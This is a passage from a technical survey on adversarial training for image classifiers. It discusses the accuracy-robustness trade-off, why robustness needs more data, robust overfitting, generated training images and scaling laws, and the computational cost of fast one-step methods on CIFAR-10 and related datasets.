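Zhang and colleagues also gave an example of an unavoidable trade-off. Points lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label changes after every interval of length ε. A classifier that follows these changes makes no errors on unaltered points, but an attacker who can move any point by ε can always push it across a boundary. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

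This example works only because points with different labels are so close together. Yang and colleagues checked whether the same is true of real images. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between each image and the closest training image of another class, with these results:

| Images | Smallest distance from test to training images | Smallest distance within the training set | Budget in their tests |
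|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Restricted ImageNet contains only some of the ImageNet classes. The results exclude a few SVHN and Restricted ImageNet images that were extremely noisy or were duplicates with different labels. On CIFAR-10, an attacker would have to change two images from different classes by more than 0.1 each, or about 27 steps out of 255, to make them identical. The usual budget is 8 steps.

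Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust if any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from its input to the nearest possible image of each class and chooses the closest class. For an unaltered image, the distance is zero for the correct class and at least 2r for the others. An attack smaller than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so the correct class remains the closest.

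The proof is sound, but building this classifier would require every image that could belong to each class, and a training set contains only a few of them. The measurements show that a test photograph of a cat is far from every training photograph of a dog, but not that it is close to any training photograph of a cat. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation within their samples doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the full range of images.

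Large ℓ∞ distances are also weak evidence because a single colour value can produce one. Two unrelated photographs almost always differ by more than 54 steps out of 255 in at least one of their 3,072 values. If the CIFAR-10 photographs were given random labels, most distances between differently labelled photographs would still be as large, except between near-duplicates, but no classifier could learn to predict random labels for new images.

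The toy model of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Yang and colleagues object that its two classes overlap, which is true of the full distribution because the noise has no limit. But in a sample of 50,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, the closest two inputs with different labels would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature, while twice the attack budget is 0.12. The sample looks very well separated, even though no classifier can have both 99% clean accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy on new inputs. Measuring separation in a finite set of images therefore cannot rule out an unavoidable trade-off.

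Yang and colleagues' experiments better support their view that training methods are at fault. After PGD training on CIFAR-10, their network correctly classified 99.8% of the unaltered training images and about 93% of the attacked ones. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network could therefore fit the training images both accurately and robustly, but it did much worse on new images.

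Adding dropout reduced this failure. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) of a network trained with TRADES from 91.85% to 94.10%, and its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. Standard training with dropout reached 96.66% clean accuracy. The gap remained large on CIFAR-10, where the highest clean accuracy of any robust method with dropout was 86.43%, compared with 93.87% for standard training.

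### Can limited data explain the loss?

Training on altered inputs with correct labels can make a model less accurate when training data are scarce, even though it only adds true information. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed this for linear regression, in which a linear model predicts a number instead of a class, in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. In their analysis, the data contain no noise, and the true weights would predict every original and altered input perfectly.

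Suppose a problem has three inputs with true weights of 1, 0 and 1, and the training set contains only the point (0, 0, 1). This point determines the third weight but gives no information about the other two. Many training methods favour small weights when several sets of weights fit the data, so the model learns 0, 0 and 1, which is wrong only in the first weight.

Adding the point (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is 1, forces the first two weights to add up to 1. The smallest such weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight has improved, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong by 0.5. If the second input varies much more than the first in ordinary data, this new mistake matters more than the improvement. For instance, if the inputs are uncorrelated and the average squares of the first two are 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.

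One more training point, such as (1, 0, 0), would determine all the weights and remove the error. Raghunathan and colleagues proved more generally that the extra points cannot increase the error if the combined data determine every weight. They also found that the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as the training set grew, and suggested that it might disappear with unlimited data.

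Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, found that with very few training images, adversarially trained networks were more accurate on clean images than standard ones, especially on MNIST. As the training set grew, they became less accurate than the standard networks. The two findings are compatible if the accuracy loss first grows and then shrinks with more data, but neither experiment can show whether it eventually reaches zero.

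The gaps in Bunzel's comparison fit the limited-data explanation fairly well. Ordinary accuracy drops more on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, than on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000. But a problem with 100 classes is also harder in other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the amount of data.

Raghunathan and colleagues assume that an accurate and robust classifier exists, because people can recognise both the original and altered images. They disagree with Tsipras and colleagues on this point, and their theory does not prove it for photographs. If they are right, more data should reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy. They also studied robust self-training, which other researchers introduced in 2019 to make use of unlabelled images, and proved that in noiseless linear regression it gives the best possible robustness without increasing the ordinary error.

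### Recent theoretical work

Mathematicians have also studied this loss of accuracy geometrically. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare the best possible classifier under attack with the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest errors on unaltered data. They measure the largest distance by which the two classifiers' decision regions differ.

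They proved that, within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most

C × √ε if the boundary of the Bayes classifier may have corners, or
C × ε if it is smooth

The constant C depends on the data. The robust classifier's boundary therefore approaches the Bayes classifier's boundary as the budget shrinks, and approaches it faster if the Bayes boundary is smooth. This supports the view that a small budget need not cause a large change, provided the classifier is flexible enough. The proof allows the classifier to be any region of the input space, whereas earlier results about unavoidable trade-offs often considered only simple classifiers, such as linear ones.

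The result does not give a useful figure for image classifiers. It covers only two classes, and the probability of each must change fast enough near the boundary. In the smooth case, C also grows in proportion to the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and multiplying that by a budget of 8/255 gives about 96. Colour values only range from 0 to 1, so the limit is meaningless unless the rest of C is very small.

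The limits also apply to finite training sets, but only enormous ones. Ignoring constants, the number of CIFAR-10 images required would have nearly 7,000 digits even at the most optimistic rate in the proof. A small distance between boundaries can still cause many errors if many images lie near them. The theorem therefore makes an inherent trade-off look less severe in principle, but it does little to explain the eight points lost in practice.

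Wang suggests that part of the trade-off comes from a network's last layer. Most classifiers end with a fully connected layer, which multiplies the image's features by a set of weights for each class and picks the class with the highest total. A classifier can instead store a typical set of features for each class and pick the class whose set is closest to the image's features. In an experiment with a ResNet-34 trained without adversarial examples, the distance-based version kept much higher accuracy under a gradient attack. Wang argues that when the features change, distances change proportionally less than the fully connected layer's scores, which helps against attacks but makes similar classes harder to tell apart.

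The two kinds of layer can make exactly the same decisions, however. If z is the list of features and w is the stored list for a class, then

‖z − w‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖w‖² − 2 z·w

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so the closest class is the one with the highest value of z·w − ‖w‖²/2. A fully connected layer can compute this value too. Any difference in robustness must therefore come from the features each network learns or from how well the gradients guide the attack.

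### Training methods that aim to reduce the loss

Recent methods change how the classifier trains on difficult images. Wang, Ye and colleagues studied CIFAR-10 training images that a network labels correctly but can misclassify after a change of less than 0.8/255. Weakening the attacks on these images during training affected clean accuracy but hardly changed robustness, whereas weakening them on the other images greatly reduced robustness. Some of the usual loss in clean accuracy may therefore bring no benefit.

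Their method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), uses weaker attacks on the images near the boundary. It also makes two variants of each image, for example by cropping it differently, and attacks both. The network then learns to give a blend of the two attacked variants the same blend of the predictions for the unattacked variants. The following results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

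| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| Cons-AT, an earlier consistency method | 83.42% | 47.72% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |

RAAT was better than PGD training on both measures, but only by 0.8 and 1.2 points. Bunzel reports 93.02% clean accuracy for a standard ResNet-18, so RAAT's is still more than nine points lower. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, RAAT had almost the same clean accuracy as PGD training (87.54% versus 87.49%), and its robust accuracy was 0.8 points higher.

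Wang and Liu (2025) base a related method on the idea that networks learn hard adversarial examples too thoroughly. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned but Boundary Says Sorry*, they found that a trained network's internal response was more stable for attacks that still fooled it than for attacks it resisted. Their method therefore lets the response change smoothly as an image approaches the decision boundary.

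Wang and Liu report a tiny improvement over ReBAT, an earlier method. On CIFAR-10, their method had 82.27% clean accuracy, compared with 82.09% for ReBAT, and 50.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.72%. These differences could easily be due to chance, since results for a single method often varied by 0.2 points or more in Wang, Ye and colleagues' repeated runs. Adding RAAT to ReBAT gave a somewhat larger improvement, to 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% under AutoAttack.

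### Combining a robust and a standard classifier

A developer can also keep a standard classifier and combine its predictions with those of a robust one. Suppose the standard classifier has a weight of 0.4 and the robust one 0.6. On an unaltered photograph of a cat, the robust classifier gives "dog" 50% and "cat" 35%, while the standard one gives "cat" 100%. The combined score for "cat" is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 35% = 61%, compared with 30% for "dog", so the combined prediction is correct.

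Under attack, the standard classifier may give "dog" a probability of 100% for a picture of a cat. If the robust classifier gives "cat" 85% and "dog" 10%, the combined scores are 51% for "cat" and 46% for "dog", so the answer is still correct. But if it gives 70% and 20%, "dog" wins by 52% to 42%. The combination works well only if the robust classifier's confidence is very high when it is right and low when it is wrong.

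MixedNUTS (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) increases this difference in confidence by transforming the classifiers' scores before combining them. It has only three adjustable numbers and requires no retraining, whereas an earlier method, adaptive smoothing, adds a network that chooses the weights for each image. Bai and colleagues reported that MixedNUTS raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 7.86 points and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.87 points.

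According to Bunzel, MixedNUTS also loses the least clean accuracy of any CIFAR-10 model for the ℓ∞ budget. It is 4.27 points behind the best standard model, which puts its clean accuracy at 95.23%. This is a much larger improvement than the recent training methods achieved, but the system runs two networks on every image. The result also doesn't show that a single adversarially trained network can be this accurate, because the standard network supplies much of the accuracy.

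### When adversarial examples improve clean accuracy

Training on adversarial examples can make a classifier more accurate on ordinary images. Szegedy and colleagues saw a slight improvement on MNIST. Tsipras and colleagues later found one when training images were scarce. They suggest that a good classifier for MNIST's handwritten digits has to ignore small changes anyway, so the attacks provide useful extra examples.

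In 2019, Xie, Tan and colleagues published AdvProp, a method that improved ordinary accuracy when training on the full ImageNet training set. They argued that original and adversarial images produce signals with different averages and ranges inside the network, and that mixing them disrupts batch normalisation. AdvProp therefore uses separate batch normalisation layers for the two kinds of image but the same weights for both in the rest of the network. After training, the network drops the batch normalisation layers for adversarial images.

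AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, by 0.7 points, and larger networks generally benefited more. However, it aimed to improve accuracy rather than resistance to attack, and the final classifier omits the layers that had adapted to adversarial images.

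## Why does it need more data, and what do larger models and synthetic images add?

Yang and colleagues' PGD-trained network resisted attacks on its training images much better than attacks on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues had already seen the same gap on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). They suspected that the 50,000 training photographs were enough for ordinary classification but too few for robust classification. Extra images, real and generated, have since brought large gains on CIFAR-10, and larger networks seem to help mainly when there are enough training images.

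### How many more examples does robustness take?

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can require far more data in a simple artificial problem. Each input is a list of d numbers, and the two classes have opposite averages, θ and −θ. The entries of θ are typically about 1 in size. Every number contains random noise with standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times the fourth root of d, so a single number is weak evidence of the class. The learner has to estimate θ from labelled examples.

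A simple method is to multiply each example by its label and use the average of the results as the weights of a linear classifier. Suppose d is 10,000, each entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 6. With only one example, the weights are mostly noise, but the classifier still labels about 99.7% of new inputs correctly, because the noise largely cancels over 10,000 numbers while the signal adds up.

If an attacker can change every number by 0.5, the attack lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the earlier linear example. Noise in the weights adds to this sum instead of cancelling out. With one training example, the average score is about 10,000 and the attack subtracts about 24,000, so the classifier gets nearly every attacked input wrong. With 16 examples, averaging removes three quarters of the noise, the attack subtracts only about 7,300, and accuracy under attack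 is about 99.4%.

In general, one example is enough for an ordinary error of 1% in this problem. For a small fixed budget ε, the number n needed for robustness satisfies

c₁ × ε² × √d / log d ≤ n ≤ c₂ × ε² × √d

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Apart from the logarithm, a hundred times as many inputs therefore require ten times as many examples.

The lower limit applies to every learning method, however much computation it uses. With few examples, the best estimate of θ has small entries. If every entry is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. The two classes then look the same to anyone who has only those examples, so any classifier learned from them is wrong about half the time. The attacker needs the training examples but not the classifier, so the same change works against every classifier trained on them. This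 is a simple case of the transfer of attacks that researchers see between deep networks.

The gap depends on the kind of data. If every number is +1 or −1, a classifier can round its inputs back to those values, which undoes any change smaller than 1. Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example can then be enough for robustness too, although linear classifiers without the rounding still need many more. This may be why MNIST, with its nearly black-and-white digits, was much easier than CIFAR-10. The thresholds Mądry and colleagues found in their MNIST network work in much the same way. When Schmidt and colleagues built thresholds into networks, the networks needed far fewer training digits to reach a given robust accuracy, but the same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

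For photographs, the evidence comes from experiments that vary the size of the training set. SVHN is the most useful dataset for this because it has over 600,000 training images. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

### Robust overfitting

With too few images, longer training can make a network less robust. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robust accuracy after each epoch (pass through the training set). They cut the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. Robust accuracy on test images jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell gradually to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting. In standard training, accuracy on new images usually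 keeps improving or levels off, so developers train for as long as they can.

The same thing happened on all four datasets in their tests. These are robust accuracies under PGD for the ℓ∞ budgets:

| Images | Budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

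With ℓ2 budgets, the drop ranged from 1.2 points on SVHN to 31.8 on ImageNet. ImageNet is the largest of the four datasets, so a large training set evidently doesn't prevent a large drop by itself.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. Much of the apparent advantage of newer methods over PGD training had come from when their developers stopped training. PGD training with early stopping reached 56.8% robust accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

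Rice and colleagues chose the best epoch using the test images, which makes 56.8% slightly too high. A fair procedure sets aside some training images for this choice. They also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, networks of different sizes, penalties on large weights, masking part of each training image, and blending pairs of training images. None of these did better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images did, but only at certain epochs, because robust accuracy varied widely from one epoch to the next.

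Weight averaging is a second remedy. After each update, the training program also updates a running average of the weights:

average ← τ × average + (1 − τ) × current weights

If τ is 0.9995, the average mainly reflects the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images. The current weights shift with each batch and its attacks, and averaging smooths out these shifts. Developers test and use the averaged network.

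Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared PGD training with and without weight averaging on small networks. On CIFAR-10, averaging raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 21.44% to 26.90%. They used 1,000 images held out from training to choose each network's best epoch, so averaging helped even with early stopping. They state that all methods used averaging, which conflicts with the separate results for PGD training without it, so the two versions may differ in other ways.

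### Unlabelled photographs

Early stopping and averaging only limit the damage from a small training set. Labelled photographs are expensive, but Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues argued in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that robustness doesn't need many of them. Robustness mostly requires a prediction to stay the same under small changes to the image, and a training program can check this without knowing the right label. Standard classifiers are already accurate on unaltered images, so they can supply labels that are usually correct.

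Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train a standard classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled images.
3. Train a new classifier on both sets with TRADES.

Carmon and colleagues proved that a similar method works in Schmidt and colleagues' artificial problem. The learner needs only as many labelled examples as ordinary classification does, and the rest can be unlabelled. Wrong labels do little harm. If a third of them are wrong, the average of the examples is only a third as long, but it still points in the direction of θ, and the noise shrinks with more examples. Irrelevant images do more harm. If only half of the unlabelled images belong to one of the two classes, the learner needs twice as many relevant images, and so four times as many images in total.

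For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. The table gives accuracy under the strongest attack they tried on each classifier, at a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, 500,000 extra images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
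| Standard self-training, the same extra images | 96.4% | 0% |

The extra photographs improved both accuracies, as Raghunathan and colleagues' theory of limited data would suggest. The last row shows that the photographs gave no robustness without adversarial training. These tests predate AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies may be somewhat too high.

The labels added little. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 additional images, and robust accuracy still rose by 4 to 10 points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), published at the same time, also found that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

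Extra data also changes how much a larger network helps. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) lists the leading RobustBench results of the time, including two networks that Gowal and colleagues had trained both with and without outside images. WideResNet-34-20 is 34 layers deep and 20 times the standard width, and WideResNet-70-16 is deeper but slightly narrower:

| Network | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Robust accuracy, with outside images |
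|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-20 | 56.82% | 62.76% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 65.87% |

Without outside images, the deeper network was only 0.3 points better. With them, it was 3.1 points better.

### Generated images

A developer who has no suitable photographs can generate images instead, usually with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. Developers often train the generator on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs as the classifier. Its images still help, probably because ordinary training does not use all the information in the photographs. A good generator produces many plausible combinations of their shapes and colours, and each new image gives the classifier another point around which its prediction must stay stable.

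If this is right, more realistic images should help more. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) describes an experiment with six million images from one diffusion model. The researchers trained a second network to tell real images from generated ones and used its scores to sort the images into ten equal groups, from most to least realistic. They then trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 plus each group in turn. Robust accuracy was up to four points higher with the most realistic group than with the least realistic.

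By 2023, researchers were using better diffusion models and as many as 50 million generated images. Wang, Pang and colleagues developed the most successful method that year. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack with a WideResNet-70-16, and that a later change to the network's architecture raised this to 71.07%.

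### A formula for size, data and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether greater scale alone could solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings, five of which used the same diffusion model with different numbers of steps, since fewer steps give cruder images. The project included 238 training runs.

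They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a recognition network extracts from generated and real images. An FID of zero means the average features and their variation match exactly. Across the seven settings, FID ranged from 35.54 for the worst images to 1.65 for the best.

They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the scale of training. With their fitted values, it is

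L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 × (1 + FID)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. L is the TRADES loss on test images, which they converted to accuracy under a 40-step attack with a straight-line fit:

robust accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. The third depends only on image quality, so enlarging the network or the training set cannot reduce it. For the largest of the eight networks, trained on 100 million of the best images, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, and the predicted accuracy is 71%. Doubling the network's size would add about 0.7 percentage points, and doubling the data would add about 1.2. Perfectly realistic images would add about 3.5 points with no change in network or dataset size.

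The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, and minimising L under this limit gives

best N ∝ (operations)^0.48 and best D ∝ (operations)^0.52

With ten times the computation, a developer should therefore use a network about 3 times as large and about 3.3 times as many images. This is close to the rule for language models, where model size and training data grow at the same rate. When Bartoldson and colleagues instead estimated the exponents from the training curves, they got 0.56 for network size and 0.43 for the number of images with good images, but 0.73 and 0.27 with the crudest ones. The gap arises because adding poor images helps less than enlarging the network.

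By this rule, the leading network of 2023 was too large for its training set. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network on more images, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.59%, about one percentage point higher than the larger network's.

Their best network had 366 million weights and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. It trained on 300 million distinct generated images, some of them repeated to bring the total to 500 million, with one real photograph for every seven generated images. Training took over 10²¹ operations. Another network, trained only on generated images, still reached 71.7% under AutoAttack.

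### How far can the formula be trusted?

The formula predicts that the best network will be about 73.7% accurate under the 40-step attack. Accuracy is normally about one point lower under AutoAttack, so the prediction there is about 72.7%. The network did about a point better than that, perhaps because its training included real photographs.

The predictions for much larger scales are far less certain. With unlimited computation and perfectly realistic images, the formula's prediction levels off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues put human level at about 90% after a test with three people, and estimated that reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. For that, 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024 would need about 3,000 years.

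The networks used to fit the formula took at most about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so 10³⁰ is more than nine powers of ten beyond the data. The researchers also fitted curves by two other methods, using results from the same set of experiments, and the predictions diverge well before 10³⁰. At 10²⁵ operations, for images with an FID of 1.76, the three methods predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63. The straight-line fit converts these to robust accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%.

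The figure of 10³⁰ is especially sensitive to small changes in the target or the ceiling because the curve is almost flat there. With the rounded values above, the formula gives 88.7% at 10³⁰ operations and can never exceed 89.8%. Changing the target or the ceiling by one percentage point could therefore change the required computation by many powers of ten, or make the target unreachable. The ceiling is an extrapolation to an FID of zero, which no generator in the experiments achieved. Another of the three methods gives a ceiling of about 87%, and with the best images available in 2024, the formula would level off at about 84%.

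The formula also describes only one training method on one kind of network. A better method would have different constants, and Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that progress would require better algorithms and architectures. Their most reliable prediction is that scaling up the same method will bring slow gains. Ten times the computation used for their best network would add about 2.4 points if the images did not improve.

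Results since 2024 are consistent with the predicted ceiling but barely test it. Those from MeanSparse, Wang's method, and Habibi and colleagues are not near the ceiling. They also don't show what training at a much larger scale would achieve, because the first two changed existing networks and the third used no adversarial training.

### Larger images and vision transformers

The formula may not apply to ImageNet, where images are larger and there are 100 times as many classes. Bartoldson and colleagues did not train on ImageNet, but they cite *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) as evidence that larger models are more robust. At a budget of 4/255, the highest robust accuracy on ImageNet has risen from the 37.3% that Rice and colleagues obtained with early stopping to the 62.12% that Bunzel reports. The second figure was measured with a stronger attack,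 so the true improvement is probably larger. But the networks and training methods also differ, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to scale.

Many recent image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and calculate how much attention to give each one. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, studied when such a network can fit its training images almost perfectly under attack and still be robust on new ones. In their simplified model, one patch of each image contains a signal that identifies the class, and the others contain only noise. An attacker can change every patch by up to τ, measured in the ℓ2 norm. If the signal has size s, the share of errors on new images under attack is at most

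exp(−K × (1 − τ/s)²)

where K grows with the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Without an attack, the limit is exp(−K). If this is one in 100 million, an attack half as strong as the signal raises it to one in 100, because the exponent falls to a quarter of its size.

The size of the attacks during training also affects what the network learns. With small attacks, it learns to attend more to the patch with the signal, much as in standard training. Moderate attacks cancel this learning, so the network attends to all patches nearly equally and behaves like a linear classifier. It can still be robust, but only with a stronger signal or more training images. With attacks larger than the signal, the guarantee no longer applies.

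This theory does not contradict the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues observed, because it assumes data that is much easier to learn from than real photographs. It assumes that all images in a class share exactly the same signal and that the noise never resembles it. It also requires the number of values in each patch to exceed the square of the number of training images, even ignoring other factors. For CIFAR-10, that is 2.5 billion values per patch, whereas a typical patch of 16 × 16 pixels has 768. The theorem shows that overfitting need not destroy robustness, but developers can't use it to decide when to stop training.

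### Do generated images inflate the scores?

Among hundreds of millions of generated images, some will closely resemble test images by chance. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this gives a classifier an unfair advantage, since it effectively trains on near-copies of the test images. They found that generated sets resembled the CIFAR-10 test images much more closely than the original training set did, and that classifiers improved most on the test images with the closest matches. Training on only the 1% of generated images most similar to the test images could give about the same robustness as training on all of them. Pan and Yao cite this work as a reason to ban outside and generated data from their benchmark.

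The similarity is real, but it does not prove that the scores are too high. If the generator has never seen the test images, its output should resemble any new photographs of the same kind equally well, and the classifier should do equally well on those photographs. The experiment with 1% of the images has a different problem because it chose them by their similarity to the test set, which a developer would not normally know. It shows that images similar to the test set are very useful, as the explanation based on limited data also predicts.

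The objection is more convincing as a warning about other uses of the method. CIFAR-10 has small images and only ten classes, so a generator can cover it unusually densely, and the method may help less where good generators or enough images are not available. Researchers could check directly for inflated scores by collecting new photographs in the same way as CIFAR-10 and attacking the same networks on them. If the gain from generated images were much smaller on the new photographs than on the original test set, Pan, Tang and colleagues would be right.

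## How much more computation does it take, and can this be reduced?

Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about eight or nine times as much computation as standard training on the same images, and nearly all of the extra computation goes into searching for attacks. Training with a one-step attack takes less than twice as much as standard training. On small images, the best one-step methods come close to the robustness of PGD training, but in some runs the network suddenly loses nearly all its resistance to stronger attacks. Researchers have proposed several explanations and many remedies for this collapse, but few of the remedies work on every network and dataset.

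### Counting the passes

A forward pass, which takes an image through the network's layers to produce a prediction, is a convenient unit of computation. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how the loss changes with each layer's inputs and with its weights. Each of these two calculations takes about as much work as the forward pass, so a standard training step takes about 1 + 2 = 3 units.

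An attack step needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights, so a program can skip the second calculation. The step then costs 1 + 1 = 2 units. For each image, PGD training with K attack steps therefore costs about

2K + 3

units. With ten steps that is 23 units, or 7.7 times a standard step. TRADES costs a little more. It needs a prediction for the original image before the attack (1 unit), the ten attack steps (20), and an update that uses both the original and the altered image (6). The total is 27 units, nine times a standard step.

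The scaling formula of Bartoldson and colleagues provides a check on the figure of 27 forward passes. It puts training with the TRADES loss at about 7,822 operations per weight and image. A convolutional network applies each weight at many places in the image, so one forward pass through a WideResNet-28-10 with 36.5 million weights takes about 5.24 billion multiplications and as many additions, or about 287 operations per weight. Twenty-seven passes take about 7,760 operations per weight, which is within 1% of the formula's result.

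Many researchers instead count K + 1 passes in each direction. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven forward and eleven backward passes for ten-step PGD training and one of each for standard training, so by this count PGD training takes eleven times as much computation. The count assumes that a backward pass takes as much computation in an attack step as in a weight update. This is true of programs that calculate the weight gradients at every attack step and then discard them, but the count is too high for programs that skip them.

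Training on FGSM examples takes 2 + 3 = 5 units of computation by the more careful count, or 1.7 times as much as a standard step. A learned attacker can also reduce the number of attack steps, but training it uses part of the computation saved.

### Free adversarial training

In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues found a way to avoid separate attack steps altogether. The backward pass of a weight update already takes the gradient down to the network's first layer, and continuing it to the image adds very little work. They had used this trick to speed up training against a single universal pattern. In "free" adversarial training, they applied it to a separate change for each image in the batch:

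1. Add the current changes to the images in the batch.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and calculate the gradients for the weights and for the images together.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss, and move the changes in the direction that raises it, within the budget.
4. Repeat these steps several times on the same batch, then carry the changes over to the next one.

Each repetition of a batch takes about as much computation as a standard training step. If the program repeats every batch eight times and goes through the training set 12 times instead of 96, the total computation is about the same as for standard training.

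The saving has two drawbacks. The attack is always one update out of date, because it uses gradients from before the latest change to the weights. The network also trains on the same few images several times in a row and makes fewer passes through the whole training set.

### One step from a random start

In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter added PGD's random starting point to FGSM. Their training loop is the same as PGD's, except that it takes one large attack step instead of ten small ones. Suppose the budget and the step size are both 8/255. A value that starts 3/255 in the harmless direction ends 5/255 in the harmful one. A value that starts 3/255 in the harmful direction would end at 11/255, so the program brings it back to 8/255. Half of the values end at 8/255 and the rest end between 0 and 8/255, whereas plain FGSM moves every value by exactly 8/255. The random start makes the attack slightly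 weaker on average but much more varied, which often prevents the network from overfitting to it.

### How much time the shortcuts save

Published results for fast methods are hard to compare because their developers used different networks and training schedules. Pan and Yao therefore rewrote over twenty methods in a single program for their FastAT Benchmark. Every CIFAR method trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, with three random seeds and no outside images. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 8/255, with the standard deviation across the three runs:

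| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 s |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 s |
| Free adversarial training | 75.20% | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 s |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.66% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 s |
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 s |

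NuAT and LIET extend one-step methods. NuAT penalises differences between the network's predictions for the original and altered images in a batch, using the nuclear norm to measure the overall size of the table of differences. LIET removes information about the labels from the training attack. Both came within about half a point of PGD training and took around 40% as long.

FGSM training saves less time than expected from the number of passes. PGD training, with ten attack steps, should take 4.6 times as long as FGSM training, but it took 3.5 times as long. Part of every run, such as loading the images and testing the network after each epoch, takes the same time with either attack.

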